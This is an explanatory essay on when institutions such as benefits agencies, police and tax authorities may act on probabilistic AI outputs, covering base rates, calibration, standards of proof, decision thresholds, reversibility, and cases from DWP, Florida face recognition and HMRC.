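# When institutions may act on probabilistic AI outputs

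## What does it mean for an institution to act on a probabilistic AI output?

Police forces, courts, benefits agencies, universities and companies use AI systems to help decide whom to investigate and whom to penalise. These systems produce scores, matches, classifications or answers that are probabilistic, meaning they are likely, but not certain, to be correct. An institution acts on such an output when it treats a person differently because of it, for example by opening a file or sending a bill. It will do this to some people by mistake, and the outputs alone don't show which ones.

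In an invented example, a woman claims help with her rent from a benefits agency. A model compares her claim with thousands of past ones and puts the probability that it is fraudulent at 90 per cent, mostly because her bank account is new and three other claimants gave the same address in the past year. The shared address could point to a fraud ring or to a house that the landlord lets by the room. The agency can have an employee look at the file, which the claimant will probably never notice. It can ask her for documents, such as a tenancy agreement, or suspend her payments while it investigates. It can also conclude that she committed fraud and reclaim the money with a penalty.

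Real agencies do all of this. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a similar model on requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit money. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a December 2025 public record of the system, the model outputs the probability that a request is fraudulent. Requests classed as high risk go to an employee, who reviews the information and approves or declines the advance. Michigan went much further. Between 2013 and 2015 its automated unemployment system, MiDAS, sent tens of thousands of residents messages citing them for wrongly taking benefits, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they couldn't pay the alleged debts. In 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement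 over 3,000 false accusations.

### From a score to a yes or no

The 90 per cent in the example is a risk score, an estimate of the probability that a case has some property. Other systems raise the same problem with different kinds of output. Face-matching software measures how alike two photographs are and returns the closest candidates. Its similarity score is not the probability that both photographs show the same person. A detector raises a flag when it registers a pattern, such as machine-written prose in a student's essay or a weapon on a security camera. The Conversation's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* opens with an incident in Baltimore in October 2025, when a camera system classified a teenager's bag of Doritos as a gun and police handcuffed him.

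Language models are an unusual case because their answers usually come without a probability. As The Conversation explains, a chatbot generates a statistically likely answer rather than looking up a fact and checking it. If a user asks for a probability, the model generates that number in much the same way as the rest of the text. Suppose a caseworker asks a chatbot whether the claimant's tenancy agreement is a forgery, and it responds with a fluent paragraph concluding that it is. That paragraph is also a probabilistic output, even though it reads like a colleague's opinion.

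Before an institution can act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold above which it acts. The agency would flag the woman in the example if its threshold were 80 per cent but not if it were 95 per cent, even though her circumstances would be the same. The Conversation points out that vendors or agencies often set these thresholds quietly, so the people adversely affected seldom get to challenge them. The public record of the advances model gives no threshold, and DWP withholds most of the technical detail under a freedom-of-information exemption.

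Wherever the agency sets the threshold, it will make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive flags someone who should not be flagged, such as the honest tenant in the shared house. A false negative misses someone who should be, such as a fraudster with an old bank account and an address of his own. For a given model, lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Designers of tests for infectious disease often accept extra false positives to avoid missing a contagious patient, because a clinician will look at each case afterwards. The right threshold for an agency depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and decision theory has a formula for setting it. How many of the flagged people are innocent depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common fraud is among the people the agency screens.

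The definitions of the two errors assume that someone eventually learns the truth, but often nobody does. DWP's fairness assessment of the advances model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when the employee then refuses the payment, even if the applicant was honest. DWP has told Parliament that staff reviewed and rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, but that figure doesn't show how many were fraudulent.

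A flag can also be accurate and still lead to the wrong conclusion. In October 2026 DWP used a new power for the first time, requiring banks to flag accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the eligibility rules, for example by holding more than £16,000. These flags come from simple rule checks rather than an AI score, but they illustrate the problem. Some compensation payments don't count towards the savings limit, so a bank can be right about the money in an account while the claimant is still entitled to full benefit. Despite its title, DWP's announcement, *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, correctly states that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing".

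### Warrant, belief and acceptance

Before it acts, the agency needs epistemic warrant, meaning grounds good enough to treat a claim as true for the purpose at hand. The purpose matters because the same evidence may justify pulling a file but fall far short of justifying a penalty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* summarises the philosopher Susan Haack's account of what makes grounds good. For Haack, warrant depends on how strongly the evidence supports the claim, how secure that evidence is independently of the claim, and how much of the relevant evidence has been collected. In the case of the woman with the new bank account, her address and account may support the suspicion quite strongly if past claims like hers were mostly fraudulent. But the address records might be out of date, and nobody has spoken to the landlord or to her. By Haack's test,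 the agency's warrant is weak, mainly because it has collected so little of the evidence it could collect.

Haack also denies that degrees of warrant are probabilities. The probabilities of fraud and of no fraud must add up to one, but weak evidence may warrant neither conclusion, in which case the agency doesn't know yet. Philosophers who treat legal proof as a matter of probability dispute this. Still, anyone who reads "90 per cent" as "nearly proved" should at least ask how much evidence the figure is based on.

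Does the agency have to believe that she is a fraudster before it can act? It's not obvious what it would mean for an agency to believe anything, so the philosophical notion of acceptance is more useful. L. Jonathan Cohen defined accepting a claim as having "a policy of deeming, positing or postulating" it, so that it serves as a premise in deciding what to do. Unlike belief, which is mostly involuntary, acceptance is a choice and can vary with the situation. Bratman (1992) argued in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another where it is equally relevant. In an example of Bratman's given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief, you may sincerely believe that a ladder is stable but, because you are about to climb it, not accept that it is until you have tested it. Conversely,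 a scientist may accept a theory as a basis for research without believing that it is literally true.

Institutions have policies even if they don't have minds, so acceptance fits them well. It also gives the vague phrase "provisional confidence" a precise meaning. An institution has provisional confidence in a claim when it accepts the claim for one step and keeps the question open for the next. The agency's four options require it to accept different claims. To open the file, it need only accept that the case is worth an employee's time. To ask for documents, it must accept that there is something to explain. To suspend payment, it must accept that paying her now is a worse risk than making her wait. Only the penalty requires it to accept that she committed fraud.

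Confidence of this kind can stop being provisional without anyone deciding that it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes acceptance as a decision to stop inquiring and act as though the matter is settled, though new evidence may reopen it. If the agency suspends the woman's payments and then nobody works on her case for six months, it has in practice settled the question against her. A caseworker who reads "worth checking" on Monday may also be treating it as "probably a fraudster" by Friday, without any new evidence.

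When the law requires a fact to be proved, a judge or jury must find either that it happened or that it didn't. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, quotes the English judge Lord Hoffmann, who said there is "no room for a finding that it might have happened." Some scholars hold that a finding of fact must rest on the fact-finder's belief, while Cohen thought it should rest on acceptance. Ho (2025), in *Should We Be Convicting People We Don't Believe to Be Guilty?*, argues that a criminal conviction ordinarily depends not on whether the judge personally believes the accused guilty, but on whether the judge concludes that one would be justified in believing it, on the evidence before the court and within the rules of evidence. That seems the right model for caseworkers as well, because how much an official personally trusts the software has no bearing on whether the grounds for a decision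 are good.

### The legal ladder

Legal systems have long dealt with uncertainty by setting standards of proof, which specify how strong the evidence must be before a given action is taken. These standards can be roughly ranked from least to most demanding. Their names and details vary by country, and the table shows the usual ones in the United States and in England and Wales.

| Standard | Roughly what it demands | What it typically permits |
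|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to this person, more than a hunch | A brief police stop; in England and Wales, an arrest if it is also necessary |
| Probable cause (US) | A fair probability of a crime, or of finding evidence of one | An arrest or a search warrant |
| Balance of probabilities (in the US, preponderance of the evidence) | More likely than not | Most civil judgments, such as an award of damages |
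| Clear and convincing evidence (mainly US) | Highly probable | Graver civil orders, such as psychiatric commitment or ending parental rights |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt left | A criminal conviction |

Most of these standards have no official number. The balance of probabilities comes closest, since "more likely than not" suggests anything over 50 per cent. Scholars who want a figure for proof beyond reasonable doubt have to stipulate one; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes 95 per cent as an example. Ross calls beyond reasonable doubt a vague standard that leaves judges and juries some latitude in applying it. Even a vague standard has cut-offs, however. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* also argues that, under any account of proof, a small difference in the evidence will sometimes change a doubt from reasonable to unreasonable, and that putting a number on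 the standard only makes the cut-off explicit.

So the agency can't simply match its 90 per cent to a row in the table. Most of the rows have no figure. The model's score also reflects only the data that went into it, whereas a court applying a standard of proof weighs all the admissible evidence, including any testimony from the woman.

Many official actions, such as an agency checking one of its own files, generally require no particular suspicion. DWP mixes a control group into the high-risk requests it sends to staff, so some applicants get a human check even though the model didn't flag them. A quick check is a small burden for everyone. The department puts the median extra delay at one day for requests that the model flags and staff then approve. Other reviews are more burdensome. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department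 was trying out a model to choose claims for a larger review programme. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 per cent of the programme's reviews identify a payment error. The other claimants go through the review, and the worry that comes with it, without any error being found.

Standards of proof govern how strong the evidence must be. Institutions also use procedural gates, which are steps that someone must complete before an output may have consequences. These include corroboration from evidence that doesn't depend on the AI output, notice to the person, a hearing, and human sign-off. For example, under DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), staff may not suspend or change a benefit on a bank's flag without considering all the relevant information the department holds. This offers some protection, but fairly little, because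 the duty covers only information already in the department's records. Human sign-off can offer even less. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warned that human review of automated decisions "is not always meaningful".

The woman with the new bank account is still waiting for her rent money, and the agency must answer three questions before it takes any action beyond her file. What does a score of 90 per cent show about her, rather than about people with similar claims? If it shows what it appears to, is that enough to stop her payments, or to punish her? And who may make that decision, given that neither the model nor the company that built it is accountable to her?

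## What does a high score say about one person?

The woman's score of 90 per cent may not be a fact about her. A vendor who advertises a fraud model as "90 per cent accurate" may mean that it flags 90 out of every 100 frauds. A caseworker may take this to mean that 90 out of every 100 flagged people are fraudsters, which could be badly wrong even if the vendor's claim is true.

### Most flags can be wrong even when the model is good

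Suppose the agency runs its model over 100,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are fraudulent (the base rate). The model flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flags are correct, or about 27 per cent, a share known as the positive predictive value. So a flagged claimant is probably honest, even though the model catches nine frauds in ten. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5 per cent of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 90 per cent of the fraudulent ones.

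The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of frauds that the model flags and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, then

positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Overall accuracy hides the problem. The model classifies 94,900 of the 100,000 claims correctly, so the vendor could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 98 per cent accurate.

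The flags are still useful, because the 6,700 flagged files contain 1,800 frauds, while 6,700 files chosen at random would contain about 134. But the chance that a flag is right depends heavily on the base rate. If 20 per cent of claims were fraudulent, the same model's flags would be right about 82 per cent of the time. At a base rate of 2 per cent, the model would have to flag only about 0.2 per cent of honest claims, instead of 5 per cent, for nine in ten flags to be right.

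### Searching ten million faces

The base rate is far lower when police search a database for one culprit. Suppose they compare his photograph with 10 million stored images, using software that wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. The search will produce about ten false matches. If the database includes the culprit and the software finds him, he is one of about eleven candidates; otherwise, all the candidates are innocent. The officer can't tell from the list whether the culprit is on it.

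Real databases can be larger. Florida's police face-search system holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving-licence photos, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. At the same invented error rate, a search there would produce about 40 false matches. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more lookalikes.

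Each candidate comes with a similarity score, which people easily mistake for a probability. The software converts each face into a numerical code called a template and measures how close two templates are. Some systems express the result as a percentage and others on a scale from zero to 1,000. A score of 93 per cent means that two templates are close on that system's scale. To work out the probability that both photographs show the same man, an officer would need to know how often two photographs of one person score that high and how often photographs of strangers do. The officer would also need to estimate how likely it was, before the search, that this man was the culprit.

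A former guard at a casino in Reno, Nevada, swore that he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. Some were for people who looked nothing like the person on file. The guard thought that close to half of all alerts were wrong, while the casino's security director put the figure at around 10 per cent. One guard's memory is weak evidence of the error rate, but if even a few of those alerts happened as he described, a score of 100 per cent didn't make a match certain.

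Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, spent a night in jail after police relied on a similarity score. This account is largely allegation, taken from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) by his lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The pictures were blurry, and the man's face was partly in shadow and angled to the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through face-recognition software and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The sergeant allegedly didn't mention how many other candidates the search had returned or what they had scored, so the investigating officer couldn't tell whether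 another man had scored 92%.

Most of the other evidence suggested that Dillon was not the culprit. The restaurant's manager had called the culprit a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. He told the investigating officer by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Number-plate cameras hadn't recorded either of his vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. The manager did pick his photograph from a line-up, but the software had selected him because he looked like the culprit, so her choice added little evidence against him. According to the ACLU, the officer included the 93 per cent score and the line-up in his application for an arrest warrant but left out the other evidence.

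A judge signed the warrant, and deputies arrested Dillon at home in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges that October, after his lawyer produced evidence that he had been at work on the day of the alleged offense, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). That article harshly criticizes the police, but it too describes the software as having "93 percent confidence" that Dillon was the man. A similarity score doesn't reflect where anyone lives. A regular customer is very unlikely to live 300 miles from the restaurant, so the officer should have doubted the match however alike the faces were.

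### Testing whether a score is a probability

Unlike a similarity score, a fraud model's score is at least meant to be a probability. It works as one if the model is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90 per cent of the cases it scores at 90 per cent turn out as predicted. To test this, analysts sort past cases into bands, such as 80 to 90 per cent, and compare the average score in each band with the share of cases that turned out as predicted. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band, is the expected calibration error. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. A perfect Brier score is zero, and confident mistakes raise the score most.

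A calibrated score already takes the base rate into account, so the agency can quickly check whether its scores are calibrated. Suppose the agency flags every claim that scores above 80 per cent. If the scores were calibrated, more than 80 per cent of the flags would be correct. In the calculation above, only 27 per cent were, so a model with those error rates and that threshold is badly calibrated, and nobody should take the woman's 90 per cent at face value.

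Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful, though. A program that gave every claimant a score of 2 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't tell one claimant from another. A score can also rank cases well while being far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to solve. On the 87 problems that the researchers counted, its average stated chance of success was 61.7 per cent, but it solved only nine, or 10.3 per cent. It did better on the problems it had rated higher, solving 4 of the 17 rated at 75 per cent or more and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use those ratings to decide which problem to try first, but anyone who read them as probabilities would have expected about 54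 solutions.

### How well language models state their confidence

The gap is usually smaller on ordinary questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on tasks that included trivia, logic and reading comprehension. The models stated 88 per cent confidence on average and were right 79 per cent of the time. They tended to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. In one test, they had to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age. When the guess had to fall within a year of the truth, they put their chances at 34.2 per cent on average but were right 9.6 per cent of the time. Overconfidence on hard questions matters for the caseworker who asks a chatbot about a tenancy agreement, because staff will probably ask about the cases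 they find difficult, though those aren't always difficult for a model.

Models also differ a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25 per cent confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's more recent models, so an agency can't assume that an upgrade will improve calibration.

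A chatbot's confidence in an answer even depends on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models on identical answers, presented sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as a message from the user. Confidence was up to 26 per cent higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. So a caseworker who follows up a chatbot's conclusion with "how sure are you?" is likely to get an inflated figure. Pasting the conclusion into a message as if the caseworker had written it produces a better one. The paper traced most of the miscalibration to instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. This training made the models more accurate but made their confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

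None of these experiments involved benefit claims or evidence of wrongdoing. An agency would have to test a chatbot's stated confidence on its own cases before relying on it, but the agency often doesn't know the true answers to those cases.

### The same woman in different groups

Suppose the agency tests its fraud model and finds that, of 1,000 past claims that scored 90 per cent, 900 were fraudulent. Suppose also that 80 of those 1,000 claimants lived in houses that the landlord let by the room, a fact that the model doesn't record. Only 4 of those 80 claims were fraudulent, compared with 896 of the other 920. The score is correct for the whole thousand, but if the woman rents a room in such a house, the fraud rate for claimants like her is 5 per cent. If the agency also knew how long she had lived there, it could calculate another rate, which could also be correct for its group.

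Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups, the fraud rate differs between them, and the rates alone don't determine which group to use. Narrowing the group to match her more closely leaves fewer past cases, and the narrowest group contains only her. Kotsoglou (2022) argues in *The Specific Evidence Rule* that a group with one member is no longer general, so it can't support a statistical inference.

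Kotsoglou, a legal scholar, also objects that statistics about a group support the same conclusion about every member. If 96 per cent of the women at a company suffer discrimination, that figure applies equally to every woman there, including the 4 per cent who don't. Kotsoglou argues that science can't settle whether a court may treat people as a group in this way, because the answer depends on legal and political values, such as respect for personal autonomy.

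Group statistics can still have some bearing on the woman's case. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) accepts that evidence about a population can inform a forecast about one person, but says the institution should justify its choice of comparison group. That seems right. In practice, the people who design a model largely make that choice when they decide which facts to record. The agency could also ask the woman how her landlord lets the house, which would take little effort.

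Checking calibration separately for each group would catch some of these errors, but it can't make a score fair in every sense. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2017 theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose fraud is more common in one neighbourhood than another, and a score is calibrated within both. Then, except in special cases such as perfect prediction, either the honest claimants or the fraudulent ones will have different average scores in the two neighbourhoods. An honest person may therefore be more likely to get a high score because they live where fraud is more common.

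### Learning from past accusations

Calibration tests compare scores with records, and the records may be wrong. A fraud model learns from past claims that staff marked as fraudulent, and staff make mistakes. If they used to suspect people who shared an address, the model will learn to predict that suspicion, and its scores may be well calibrated as predictions of it. The woman's 90 per cent would then mean that staff used to reject nine in ten claims like hers. DWP's fairness assessment is open to this problem because it measures the model against staff decisions. Arrest records have a similar problem because, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, they reflect where police look and what police write down as well as who commits crimes.

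Suppose an agency's files show twice as many confirmed frauds per thousand claims in one town as in another. There may be twice as much fraud in the first town, or the agency may investigate twice as many claims there. If the files would look the same in both cases, any method of analysing them will give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong in one of them. More records of the same kind won't change this. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove more generally that when two states of the world would produce identical data, no method can reliably converge on the truth in both, however much data and computing power it uses.

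The agency could find out by thoroughly investigating a random sample of claims from both towns. DWP's control group of unflagged applicants is a step in this direction, although DWP still treats the employee's decision as the correct answer.

Even a model trained on accurate records can become unreliable after deployment, a problem known as drift. Fraudsters may learn to use older bank accounts, or a bank may close and force thousands of honest claimants to open new ones. The model's flags can also become less reliable because it deters fraud. If the base rate fell from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the same error rates would produce 900 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, and the positive predictive value would fall from 27 per cent to 15 per cent.

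Moving a model to a new place can cause similar problems. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which a system for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays performed differently at different hospitals. Such systems could rely on clues about which hospital had taken the X-ray, and those clues don't carry over to a new hospital. An agency therefore needs to repeat its calibration tests while a model is in use, especially after the rules or the claimants change.

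### From output to claim to decision

An institution that acts on a score usually uses data to make a claim about a person, then bases a decision on that claim. Mukundan and colleagues argue that it must justify each step separately. In their main example, an employer uses a model that predicts how long employees will stay. An applicant gets a low forecast, a manager reads it as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer rejects the applicant. The forecast may be accurate, but it doesn't measure diligence, because people also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers. And even if the applicant would leave early, the employer hasn't shown that rejecting such people improves its workforce.

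They ask for three kinds of validity in the step from data to claim. Construct validity means that the output measures what the institution thinks it measures, such as fraud rather than staff suspicion. Internal validity means that the evidence supports the relationship the institution asserts. For example, a shared address might correlate with past fraud findings only because poorer tenants share houses and the agency checks them more often. External validity means that the evidence still holds for the people and circumstances at hand. Good predictions on past claims can't establish all three.

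Their proposal puts the burden of proof on the institution. If the agency can show only that staff rejected most claims like the woman's, it must justify its action on that fact alone, and she shouldn't have to disprove the fraud. The police in Dillon's case would have had to explain how they got from two similar templates to the claim that he was the man in the restaurant. According to his lawyers, they had almost nothing to support that step.

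Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their scheme works in practice. Another fair objection is that caseworkers act on unvalidated hunches, so a strict test for software alone could leave claimants worse off. They partly answer this by demanding the same scrutiny of human alternatives, such as job interviews. They reject any universal accuracy threshold because how strong the evidence must be depends partly on how serious a mistake would be and whether the institution could reverse it.

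## How sure must an institution be, and how much does reversibility matter?

Suppose the benefits agency has tested its model properly and can rely on *p*, its probability that the woman with the new bank account committed fraud. If the agency acts against her and she is honest, it does a harm of size *C*. If it leaves her alone and she is a fraudster, it allows a harm of size *B*. Acting does harm only if she is honest, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C*. The expected harm of leaving her alone is *pB*. Acting is the less harmful choice when (1 − *p*)*C* is smaller than *pB*, which rearranges to

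*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

The probability threshold for acting depends only on how bad it is to act wrongly relative to wrongly failing to act. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the civil standard of "more likely than not". If wrongly acting is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If it is only a tenth as bad, as it might be for a quick look at a file, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09.

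The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this use of decision theory in law to papers by Kaplan in 1968 and Cullison in 1969. The ten-to-one ratio is much older. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and lawyers commonly take proof beyond reasonable doubt to express that ratio.

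Blackstone's ratio concerns the number of mistakes, while the formula concerns how bad each kind is, so courts that apply the formula's threshold may not produce Blackstone's ratio of errors. Suppose courts convict when the probability of guilt is above 0.91, and the evidence against each of 1,000 defendants makes guilt 95 per cent probable. The courts will convict all of them, including about 50 innocent people, and acquit nobody who is guilty. If the evidence makes guilt 85 per cent probable in every case, courts using the same threshold will acquit all 1,000, of whom about 850 are guilty. The philosopher Larry Laudan blamed the criminal standard for far too many false acquittals. Dei Vecchi replies, in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, that Laudan gives no good reason to attribute the number of errors to the standard. The number of false positives at an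 agency likewise depends partly on its threshold, but also heavily on which cases reach it.

Many philosophers think no probability, however high, is enough to justify punishing someone. They could still accept the formula for deciding whether to open a file or ask for a document.

### Who decides how bad a mistake is?

An agency cannot learn from fraud data how many honest tenants it may leave without rent money to stop one fraudster. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally in 1953 that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting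 a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists needn't accept anything, because they can report a probability and let someone else decide what to do. For AI, that would mean the vendor supplies the score and a public body chooses the threshold. But Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that value judgements come in earlier as well. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify borderline slides of liver tissue. Calling the unclear ones cancer risked overstating the danger, and calling them healthy risked understating it. People who build a fraud model face the same choice when they decide whether to label a claim as fraud in the training data if staff rejected it but never proved it fraudulent. The probability an agency receives therefore already depends on value judgements that other people have made.

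In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) apply Douglas's argument to algorithmic decisions. They distinguish between correctly applying the chosen threshold to the evidence and reaching the correct conclusion about the person. If a school accuses every student whose probability of cheating exceeds 95 per cent, it can apply that rule perfectly and still accuse an honest student. They think she should be able to overturn the accusation by showing that she didn't cheat. She could also separately object that the school's threshold allows too many false accusations.

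An agency loses money when it misses fraud, but the claimant suffers most of the harm from a false accusation. If the agency decides for itself how sure it must be before accusing someone, it has an incentive to set the threshold too low. A vendor has even less reason to care about the claimant. A named official who answers to the public for both kinds of harm should therefore set the threshold, and it should be public unless publishing it would actually help fraudsters.

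Dei Vecchi writes that each judge or juror could decide whether the evidence is good enough for the action at hand, or the law could fix a general standard in advance for each type of case. Laudan strongly favoured the general standard. An agency that handles thousands of claims also needs one, because otherwise a claimant's ability to pay her rent would depend on which caseworker handled her file. But the harm of a false positive varies from person to person, so learning that a claimant has no savings helps a caseworker estimate *C*.

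### Adding the chance of correction

So far, *C* has covered everything that goes wrong when the agency acts against an honest person. Some of that harm happens whatever the agency does later, while the rest happens only if nobody corrects the mistake in time. So we can write

*C* = *h* + (1 − *r*)*L*,

where *h* is the immediate harm, *L* is the lasting harm of an uncorrected error, and *r* is the chance that someone corrects the error before the lasting harm sets in.

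Suppose missing a fraud does 10 units of harm, a short suspension does 2, and an uncorrected mistake does 90 more. The threshold then depends heavily on *r*.

| Chance of timely correction (*r*) | Harm of wrongly acting (*C*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 92 | 0.90 |

The last row is effectively a permanent sanction. If the agency corrects every mistake in time, it can suspend payments on fairly weak evidence. At *r* = 0.9 it must be more than 50% sure, because the one error in ten that it fails to correct accounts for 9 of the 11 units of harm. A suspension with a 50% chance of correction needs almost as much evidence as a permanent sanction.

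This arithmetic supports the common intuition that interim measures need less proof, but only for institutions that are good at undoing their mistakes. If the woman's score of 90 per cent is calibrated, the agency could suspend her payments even at *r* = 0.5. But if only 27 per cent of such flags are correct, as in the invented example with a 2 per cent base rate, the agency shouldn't suspend them even at *r* = 0.9.

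Reversibility also affects *B*. A decision not to suspend someone today is usually reversible, because the agency can check her tenancy agreement and suspend her next month. *B* should therefore include only the loss that acting now would prevent. If most of the money is recoverable, or the check takes only a fortnight, *B* might be 2 instead of 10, which at *r* = 0.9 raises the threshold from 0.52 to 0.85. People who defend quick suspensions tend to count the whole amount of the fraud as the loss from waiting, which is right only if waiting would let the fraudster keep all the money.

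### HMRC suspends first

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, and in 2025 HMRC stopped paying 23,794 of them because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. The system matched databases and involved no AI, but its matches were still probabilistic, and officials have since published unusually detailed figures on what happened.

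The idea worked well on a small scale. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC piloted it in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office compared their details with airline passenger data and identified those who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Both departments knew that the data couldn't establish residence alone, so experienced staff first checked payroll tax records and removed people who evidently still had a job in Britain. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, suspended the payments immediately and asked for evidence. It found 61 per cent of these claimants ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit checks, and took this as support for suspending payments before receiving claimants' evidence.

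When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped the initial payroll check. The experienced staff weren't available, and managers thought the check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. The matching also accidentally covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. HMRC sent people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

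The matches included people who had cancelled a trip, because airlines send passenger details before departure, and people who had flown out but come home by ferry or train. Some residents of Northern Ireland had flown from a local airport and returned through Dublin and across the land border, so there was no record of their return. In some cases, the child had not been born when the parent was supposedly abroad.

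#### How many were really ineligible?

In the first published results, only about 6 per cent of the people whose cases HMRC seemed to have settled were ineligible. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026), published in January, reported HMRC's figures for the end of December. Payments had resumed for 17,048 claimants, HMRC had found 1,109 non-compliant, and about 5,600 cases were still open. A Treasury minister also gave MPs the figure of 1,109, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026).

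Those figures were badly misleading because HMRC had mistakenly counted cases that it had assessed but never opened, as Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains. According to the corrected numbers in HMRC's letter of 2 September 2026 to the Treasury Committee, by 27 July it had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and found about 9,300, or 39 per cent, ineligible. About 100 cases were still open.

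Besides the recording errors, the order in which cases closed distorted the early results. Even in the corrected data, ineligible claimants made up 8 per cent of closed cases in December and 41 per cent in February. Families who still lived in Britain wanted their money back and replied quickly, whereas people who had emigrated often didn't reply, so their cases stayed open longer. Anyone who judges a flagging system by the first cases to close may therefore greatly overestimate its false positives.

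The 39 per cent is also an inexact measure of how many people had moved away. HMRC ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible. The number of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, partly because people asked HMRC to reconsider. But HMRC had also started letting claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which probably let some ineligible people through.

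#### Was 39 per cent enough?

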